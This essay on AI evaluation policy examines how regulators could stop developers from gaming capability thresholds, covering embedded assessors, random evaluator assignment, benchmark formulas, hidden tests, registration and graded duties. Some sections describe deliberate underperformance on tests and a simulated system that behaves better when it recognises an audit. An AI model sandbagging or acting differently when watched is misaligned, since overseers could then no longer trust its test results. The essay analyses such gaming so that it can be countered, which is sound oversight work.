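Critics argue that this falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee who is not on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can discuss anything substantive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can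 ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI had no legal obligation to admit anyone, and an assessor who can inspect unreleased models and training data will learn far more than one who can't. But someone who knows about a suppressed test result may not be on the approved list, and is unlikely to volunteer the information in a conversation that OpenAI knows about.

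The scope of these pilots also limits what they can show about thresholds. They focus on alignment and safeguards, meaning whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. An assessor could do that work well without checking whether OpenAI's biology tests understate what a model can do.

In New York, more than 80 scientists will take part in a state-run testing programme, so developers won't choose who tests their models. But the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Its testers will therefore have less access than OpenAI's assessors, who work on terms that OpenAI influences.

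### Who may publish

Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

Conversations with staff fall under a stricter rule. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team abandoned a test after the model scored too high. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the findings. Readers then at least know that something is missing, which they need to know before they can hold a developer's silence against it.

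Charnock and colleagues recommend similar but stronger terms. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, keep editorial control and state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to rely on evaluators with full editorial control.

A regulator may not need the full report to be public if it can read it privately. Under the California recommendations, licensed verifiers would give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would protect trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but the developer couldn't use secrecy to hide from the regulator that a model had crossed a threshold.

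### Which parts of the Gujarat experiment could work for AI

Central payment is the easiest part to copy, because it needs neither more evaluators nor wider access to models. It would remove evaluators' fear of losing a fee, but they would still fear losing access unless the regulator also decided who tests the next model.

Random assignment is harder when there are few qualified evaluators. Someone who can judge a virology experiment may not be qualified to assess an attack on a power station. A regulator could keep a list of specialists for each risk, have them pass security checks in advance, and draw one at random for each model. Developers could object to an evaluator only if they gave a reason, such as a conflict of interest. If the list had three biology teams, a developer would have a one in three chance of getting the most lenient one, instead of being able to choose it.

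Conflicts of interest will be common in a field this small. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI. Since contributing to their report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California emergency services office that the governor's team consulted. These moves illustrate how few people work in the field. They don't suggest that the contributors' advice was biased, but a rule that excluded everyone with such connections could leave very few evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods in contracts, which would at least stop an evaluator from moving straight to the company it had just assessed.

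Repeating a sample of the tests looks feasible for automated evaluations. A second evaluator could use the same secure room and computers as the first, so the developer would not have to send its model anywhere else. Laboratory trials with volunteers would be much harder to repeat.

The regulator would also need to check a larger share of evaluations than in an industry with hundreds of plants. If it rechecks 20% at random, an auditor who makes ten assessments a year has an 89% chance of facing at least one check, but an AI evaluator that makes only two has a 36% chance. Since there are so few frontier models, a regulator could probably recheck part of every evaluation that keeps a model below a threshold.

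Paying evaluators for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, a technician could check a reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney. An AI regulator has no true value to compare with a score, and a second evaluator that gets a higher score may just have used a better method. The regulator could withhold part of the fee for several months after release and pay it only if nobody had by then got much better performance from the same model using methods available at the time of the test.

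## Rules that limit the developer's choice of tests

Having the regulator assign and pay the evaluator may not achieve much if the developer still decides which tests to run and what score triggers a duty. Regulators can restrict these decisions in several ways.

| Rule | What it mainly prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of tests | Choosing easy tests, settings or pass marks | Dangers outside the set, and low effort |
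| Secret or random tests | Preparing a model for known questions | Low effort |
| Registration and a full log | Reporting only convenient results | Weak tests that the developer reports honestly |
| Burden of proof on the developer | Avoiding duties because evidence is missing | Disputes about how much proof is enough |
| Stricter pass marks | Profiting from a lucky or manipulated result | Unnecessary duties for honest developers |
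| Checks after release | Large gaps between test results and real use | Harm that happens before the check |
| Gradual duties | Large savings from a small change in score | Small savings for many more developers |
| Power to designate | Relying on a low score alone | Models the authority knows too little about |

### A fixed set of tests

In the study they wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator choose the benchmarks, the settings and the threshold. Developers could still run the tests themselves. The method has five steps:

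1. The regulator picks well-known public benchmarks of general ability. Each should cost no more than about $1,000 and three days of one person's work. The regulator drops a benchmark as saturated once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score.
2. It tests many models and combines their scores using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most.
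3. It picks a reference model that it considers borderline and uses that model's combined score as the threshold.
4. Developers start with the cheapest tests. As an illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, needs no further testing. The next step sets minimums of 40% on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and 45% on MATH level 5 (competition mathematics).
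5. The regulator updates the benchmarks, settings and threshold every six months.

The study suggests six benchmarks, including HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified, which test programming, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning work. Under the suggested limits, running all six would cost at most $6,000 and take at most 18 working days, which is very little for a company that can train a frontier model.

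Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method in February 2025 on 33 models and the four cheapest benchmarks. With each score written as a fraction, the formula was

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. It scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four benchmarks, which gives

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

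The study reports 0.99 because it uses unrounded weights. Nine of the 33 models reached that threshold.

Under this method, a developer can't leave out its model's best subject, but it knows exactly how far the score must drop to fall below the threshold. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11, so losing about 3.5 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond alone would have put it below the threshold. If every developer had lowered all four results by five points, three of the nine models would have fallen below it.

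Screening models on MMLU-Pro first makes it easier for them to avoid the threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a combined score of 1.34 and would have needed to lose 13 points on MMLU-Pro to fall below the threshold. But because it scored only 68.4% on MMLU-Pro, losing 3.5 points would have ended testing after the first step. A regulator could guard against this by running the full set of tests on a random sample of the models that stop early, which would still avoid most of the extra testing.

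### Deliberate underperformance

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that some developers may try to score low, either by training the model to do badly on the tests or by doing too little to elicit its abilities. They would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect it. To limit under-elicitation, the regulator would fix the test settings. For instance, on most of the question-and-answer tests, the model would reason step by step without seeing worked examples, and its score would be the average of three runs. If the regulator got a much better score using the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's score would count.

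They also argue that a low score would damage a developer's reputation with customers. This seems a weak deterrent, because the developer could advertise a higher score from more generous settings.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' own trial shows how much can go wrong even when testers don't want a low score. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models available at the time, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. It scored 7% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the error and call the trial a proof of concept. A regulator should treat any score far below chance as a sign of a broken test, but a developer that set a slightly more generous token limit could get a low score that looked plausible.

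### Benchmarks that go out of date

At least two of the six suggested benchmarks already look unsuitable. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves thought HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025. In their trial, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH level 5, so MATH level 5 probably can't distinguish between today's leading models either.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty test cases that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Faulty tests lower scores and training on the problems raises them, so a regulator can't tell whether a score is too high or too low. Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Flawed" in "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026).

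Updating the threshold every six months would help, but the Commission has so far been slow to revise even its single compute threshold. Regular updates could also encourage developers to delay testing. The threshold will normally rise, so a developer whose model is slightly above it in May might put off the official test until after a July update.

### Adding tests of harmful behaviour

A general score can also miss a model that is mediocre overall but dangerous in one field. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" system that combines capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model produces harmful outputs or behaves dangerously. All models would undergo cheap capability tests and brief checks for manipulation and loss of control. More expensive tests on particular risks would follow for models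 that scored high enough, raised concerns or were meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis.

The proposal doesn't specify whether a model must cross both thresholds or only one. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of getting a dangerous model below each threshold, and the two chances are independent. If duties apply only when a model crosses both, the developer avoids them 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²). If crossing either is enough, the developer avoids them 9% of the time (0.3²), but a larger number of harmless models will trigger duties by mistake.

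Vanschoren accepts that safety benchmarks are immature and that their results need protection against gaming. Safeguards can also improve a model's safety results without changing what it can do, so a good safety result shouldn't cancel a high capability score.

### Secret and random tests

A regulator could keep the test questions secret or choose them at random after the developer finishes training. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer that may know others. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and the developer then trains its model.

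If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer does best by preparing for every task it thinks might be on the list. This benefits society if the developer's guess is close to what matters.

A score from a single task is very noisy, but each extra task reveals more about the list. Suppose there are N possible tasks and the evaluator uses k of them in each of t rounds. The upper limit on the harm from this leakage, as a share of its maximum, is

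kt / (kt + N)

With 400 possible tasks and 50 rounds, this is 11% if the evaluator uses one task per round and 50% if it uses eight. Using eight reduces the random error in each score by a factor of almost three. The evaluator can offset the leakage by adding tasks it had missed, but this is slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

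The developer in this model wants a high score, so the result only partly applies to a developer that wants a low one. Keeping the questions secret would stop a developer from removing just the knowledge a test covers, and weakening its AI at everything would spoil the product. But secrecy doesn't stop a developer from putting little effort into the test. A developer that runs the test itself can choose poor tools, and it also sees the questions.

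Secrecy also conflicts with self-assessment, because a developer can't work out whether a duty applies to it if it can't take the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want every question to be public when developers assess themselves. They also suggest hidden test sets. As a compromise, the developer could run a public version of the test and the regulator could run a hidden version of equal difficulty. If the model does much better on the hidden version, the developer may have trained it to fail the public one.

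Such a comparison needs many questions. With 200 questions in each version and scores of about 60%, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 10 points. With 1,000 in each, a gap of more than about 4 points would be suspicious. Hidden tests also make it harder for the public to check the regulator's work.

### Registration before testing

Medical researchers register trials so that they can't choose the most flattering result afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Researchers registered all 25 later trials before publication, and only two of these found a significant benefit on their main outcome.

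Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on an outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so their comparisons were no tougher. Companies supported 23 of the later trials, which should if anything have produced more favourable results. But all of the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000, such as in the supply of promising new drugs. And 18 of the later trials started before the public registry opened in 2000, so they were registered only after they had begun.

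For AI, registration would have to happen before the test. The developer would file:

- the exact model version and the tasks
- the prompts, tools and token limit
- the number of attempts and the rule for stopping
- how it will score failures, cheating and broken runs
- the pass mark and how it will combine several results

Software would then log every run, including abandoned ones, with its time, score and a digital fingerprint of the model file. A regulator with this log could see whether a reported score was the only one or the lowest of five, and correct for that selection.

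Developers test unfinished models constantly, so they would need to label some runs as exploratory. They should have to label each run before it starts, or they could relabel an alarming result as exploratory afterwards. Unlogged runs would also be hard to find, because a single attempt in AISI's hacking tests cost about $10, which would hardly show up in a company's computing records. The regulator would therefore have to rely on reports from staff or on evaluators inside the company.

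Logging takes little extra work because most evaluations already run on software, but it doesn't make a weak test stronger. It could even discourage testing, as in the economic models of disclosure, unless the regulator also requires a minimum set of tests.

### Assumptions that developers must justify

Another approach is to apply the duties unless the developer proves that its model is below the threshold. The EU does this for models above its compute threshold. Barnett and Thiergart would also make developers justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Besides adequate elicitation, there are two main ones for an existing model:

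- The testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous thing either.

The second assumption is strict. A model's inability to fix a failed virology experiment is reassuring only if an attacker would need that help from the model to make a pathogen. If a hired technician could provide the same help, the low score would be much less reassuring.

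Predictions about future models require further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to notice them before the dangerous ability develops. Development would have to stop if outside experts found the justifications inadequate.

The proposal makes it harder to treat an easy test as proof of safety. But Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so strict enforcement could stop much of frontier AI development. A regulator could instead apply the ordinary duties when the justification fails. It would still have to decide how much proof is enough, and a large company can afford to write a persuasive case.

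### Pass marks that make bluffing unprofitable

A pass mark can also discourage developers from seeking an exemption they don't deserve. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that knows its drug doesn't work. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, the trial brings in $5 million on average, which is less than it costs. If approval is worth $1 billion, the trial brings in $50 million on average, so the company has a reason to run it. If ineffective drugs in trials outnumber effective ones 20 to 1, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective.

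Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, shows that a regulator can remove this incentive by setting the chance of a false pass no higher than

cost of the trial / benefit of approval

He calculates a limit of about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial.

Cheap tests make it more attractive for a developer with a dangerous model to try for a false pass. In the earlier AI example, the duties cost €20 million and the tests to show that a model is below the threshold cost €8 million, so the developer would gain by trying only if the chance of a false pass were above 40%. With a set of benchmarks that costs €6,000, the chance would have to be below 0.03% to deter the developer, which no current benchmark is likely to achieve. A regulator could compensate by charging for each application. A fee of €1 million would deter such attempts if the false pass rate were below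 about 5%, but it would be a heavy burden for small companies.

These limits are maximums, and a sensible target would be lower. A 40% chance of clearing a dangerous model would be unacceptable no matter how little the developer gained, because some developers will apply without knowing that their model is dangerous.

Bates and colleagues also consider rewards that grow with the evidence. They measure evidence with an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the drug doesn't work. If the regulator caps the company's profit at the trial's cost multiplied by the e-value, an ineffective drug can't earn money on average. An AI regulator could similarly grant a short exemption for modest evidence and a longer one for strong evidence.

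The pass mark should also depend on how many tests a developer can afford. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, finds that a regulator should correct for the number of hypotheses tested if testing more of them costs nothing, but not if costs rise in proportion to the number. Automated AI benchmarks are closer to the first case, and laboratory trials with volunteers to the second.

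All these rules assume that the company can't influence the result once it has decided to run the test. Bates and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. A developer that controls the prompts and tools can make a false pass much more likely than the regulator calculated.

### Pass marks that allow for manipulation

If a regulator expects manipulation, it can add a safety margin. Suppose models that score 60 or higher are dangerous, and the regulator believes that developers can lower a score by up to 12 points. It could then exempt only models that score below 48.

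Economic theory gives some support for this. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) studied tests whose inputs an applicant can falsify at a cost. According to *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), they found that the best test sets the passing standard above the true qualifying level, so that even qualified applicants must make some effort to pass. They call this "productive falsification".

The drawback for AI is that a developer whose model honestly scores 55 deserves an exemption but has to manipulate the test to get one. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points out that rules under which nobody gains from falsifying scores avoid this burden and treat applicants more equally.

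Michaillat and McCloskey's *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* uses a similar margin for academic research, where researchers may run many analyses and report a significant one. It raises the threshold for significance until false positives are as rare as they should be, even after researchers respond to the higher threshold.

In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) model an examiner who can keep testing an applicant, while a bad applicant can spend resources to imitate a good one. They find that deterring this manipulation limits how intensively the examiner can test. A regulator that can test repeatedly might therefore do better with several moderate tests than with one decisive test, although repeated testing delays the decision.

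### Repeated applications and error budgets

Developers may also get several attempts at a test, and each extra attempt makes a lucky pass more likely. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes an error budget, which limits mistaken approvals across all attempts. This budget is part of a "delegation contract", in which a company claims that a specific system will fail less often than a stated rate, in a declared mix of uses, until an expiry date.

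deVadoss compared three ways of setting the error budget in simulations with 24 applications. The difficult cases were systems whose failure rate was exactly at the limit.

| Rule | At least one mistaken approval | Acceptable systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| Same error rate every time | 23% | 94% |
| Error rate halves after each attempt | 1% | 21% |
| Budget grows after each approval | 34% | 92% |

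The halving rule is the safest, but it soon rejects nearly everyone. The third rule limits the share of approvals that are mistaken, but not the chance of making at least one mistake. A regulator might accept this limit for minor failures, but probably not for help with biological weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic.

The contract also deals with two ways of making a test too easy. In the first, a company understates how often people use its system for difficult tasks. deVadoss proposes comparing the declared mix of tasks with real use and charging a penalty for the difference. In the simulated cases where the true failure rate was too high, companies won approval 46% of the time without a penalty and 0.2% of the time with a large one.

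In the second situation, a system recognises a test and behaves better. To counter this, the auditor would secretly select cases from real use, publish an encrypted record of the selection beforehand and reveal it afterwards. In one simulation, the system failed 6% of the time, above the 5% limit, but avoided 60% of those failures whenever it recognised a test. It passed an ordinary audit 74% of the time and one with secretly selected cases 0.2% of the time.

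All of this evidence is synthetic, and deVadoss tested no actual AI model. The method also needs someone independent to judge the outcomes. It suits frequent, visible failures, such as wrong medical advice, much better than dangerous capabilities. An auditor can't wait for customers to attempt a biological attack, so capability thresholds would still need dedicated tests.

### Checks after release

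Duties could also start as soon as users or outside testers get a far better result from a released model than the developer reported, if they used methods that were available before release. The developer might then have to explain its testing, and pay a penalty if it had hidden a better score.

This rule addresses low effort in testing, which fixed tests and registration may miss. It requires little extra work if outsiders already test the model, but it works less well for models that a company uses only internally. It also takes effect too late for some duties. A company can add filters to an online service after release, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

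### Duties that rise gradually

Duties that increase gradually with a model's score reduce the reward for manipulating that score. If duties cost €20 million once a model scores 60, a developer whose model scores 61 can save the full amount by lowering the score by two points. If the cost instead rises by €1 million per point from 50 to 70, the same reduction saves only €2 million.

Even when duties rise gradually with a model's score, a developer can save money by manipulating the score if lowering it by one point costs less than the duties avoided. Suppose lowering the score costs €600,000 per point. Manipulation would save money if €20 million in duties were spread over 20 points, at €1 million per point, but not if the regulator spread them over 40 points, at €500,000 per point. Spreading the duties over a wider range of scores also subjects more developers to them, so the regulator has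 more results to check.

Some duties are hard to divide; a company can't usefully half-protect a model against theft. A regulator could instead introduce whole duties at successive scores, such as reporting at 50, outside testing at 55, strict security at 60 and limits on release at 70. Developers would still have a reason to stay just below each threshold, but they would gain less by doing so. Starting some duties at 50 also makes it less likely that a slightly understated score would leave a dangerous model with no safeguards.

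### Designation regardless of the score

The strongest protection against a misleading score is to let an authority disregard it, as the European Commission can when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. In principle, this power covers every strategic choice a developer might make, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But the authority needs skilled staff and good information, and developers may find its decisions hard to predict.

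Designation is a weak deterrent by itself, because a developer that loses only has to accept the duties it was trying to avoid. Let d be the chance of designation. A lawful way of getting a lower score is worthwhile on average if

(1 − d)C > g

where C is the cost of the duties and g the cost of arranging the score. With C at €20 million and g at €1 million, the developer gains unless designation is at least 95% likely. If registration and reporting rules make the arrangement unlawful, the earlier €60 million penalty lowers that figure to about 24%.
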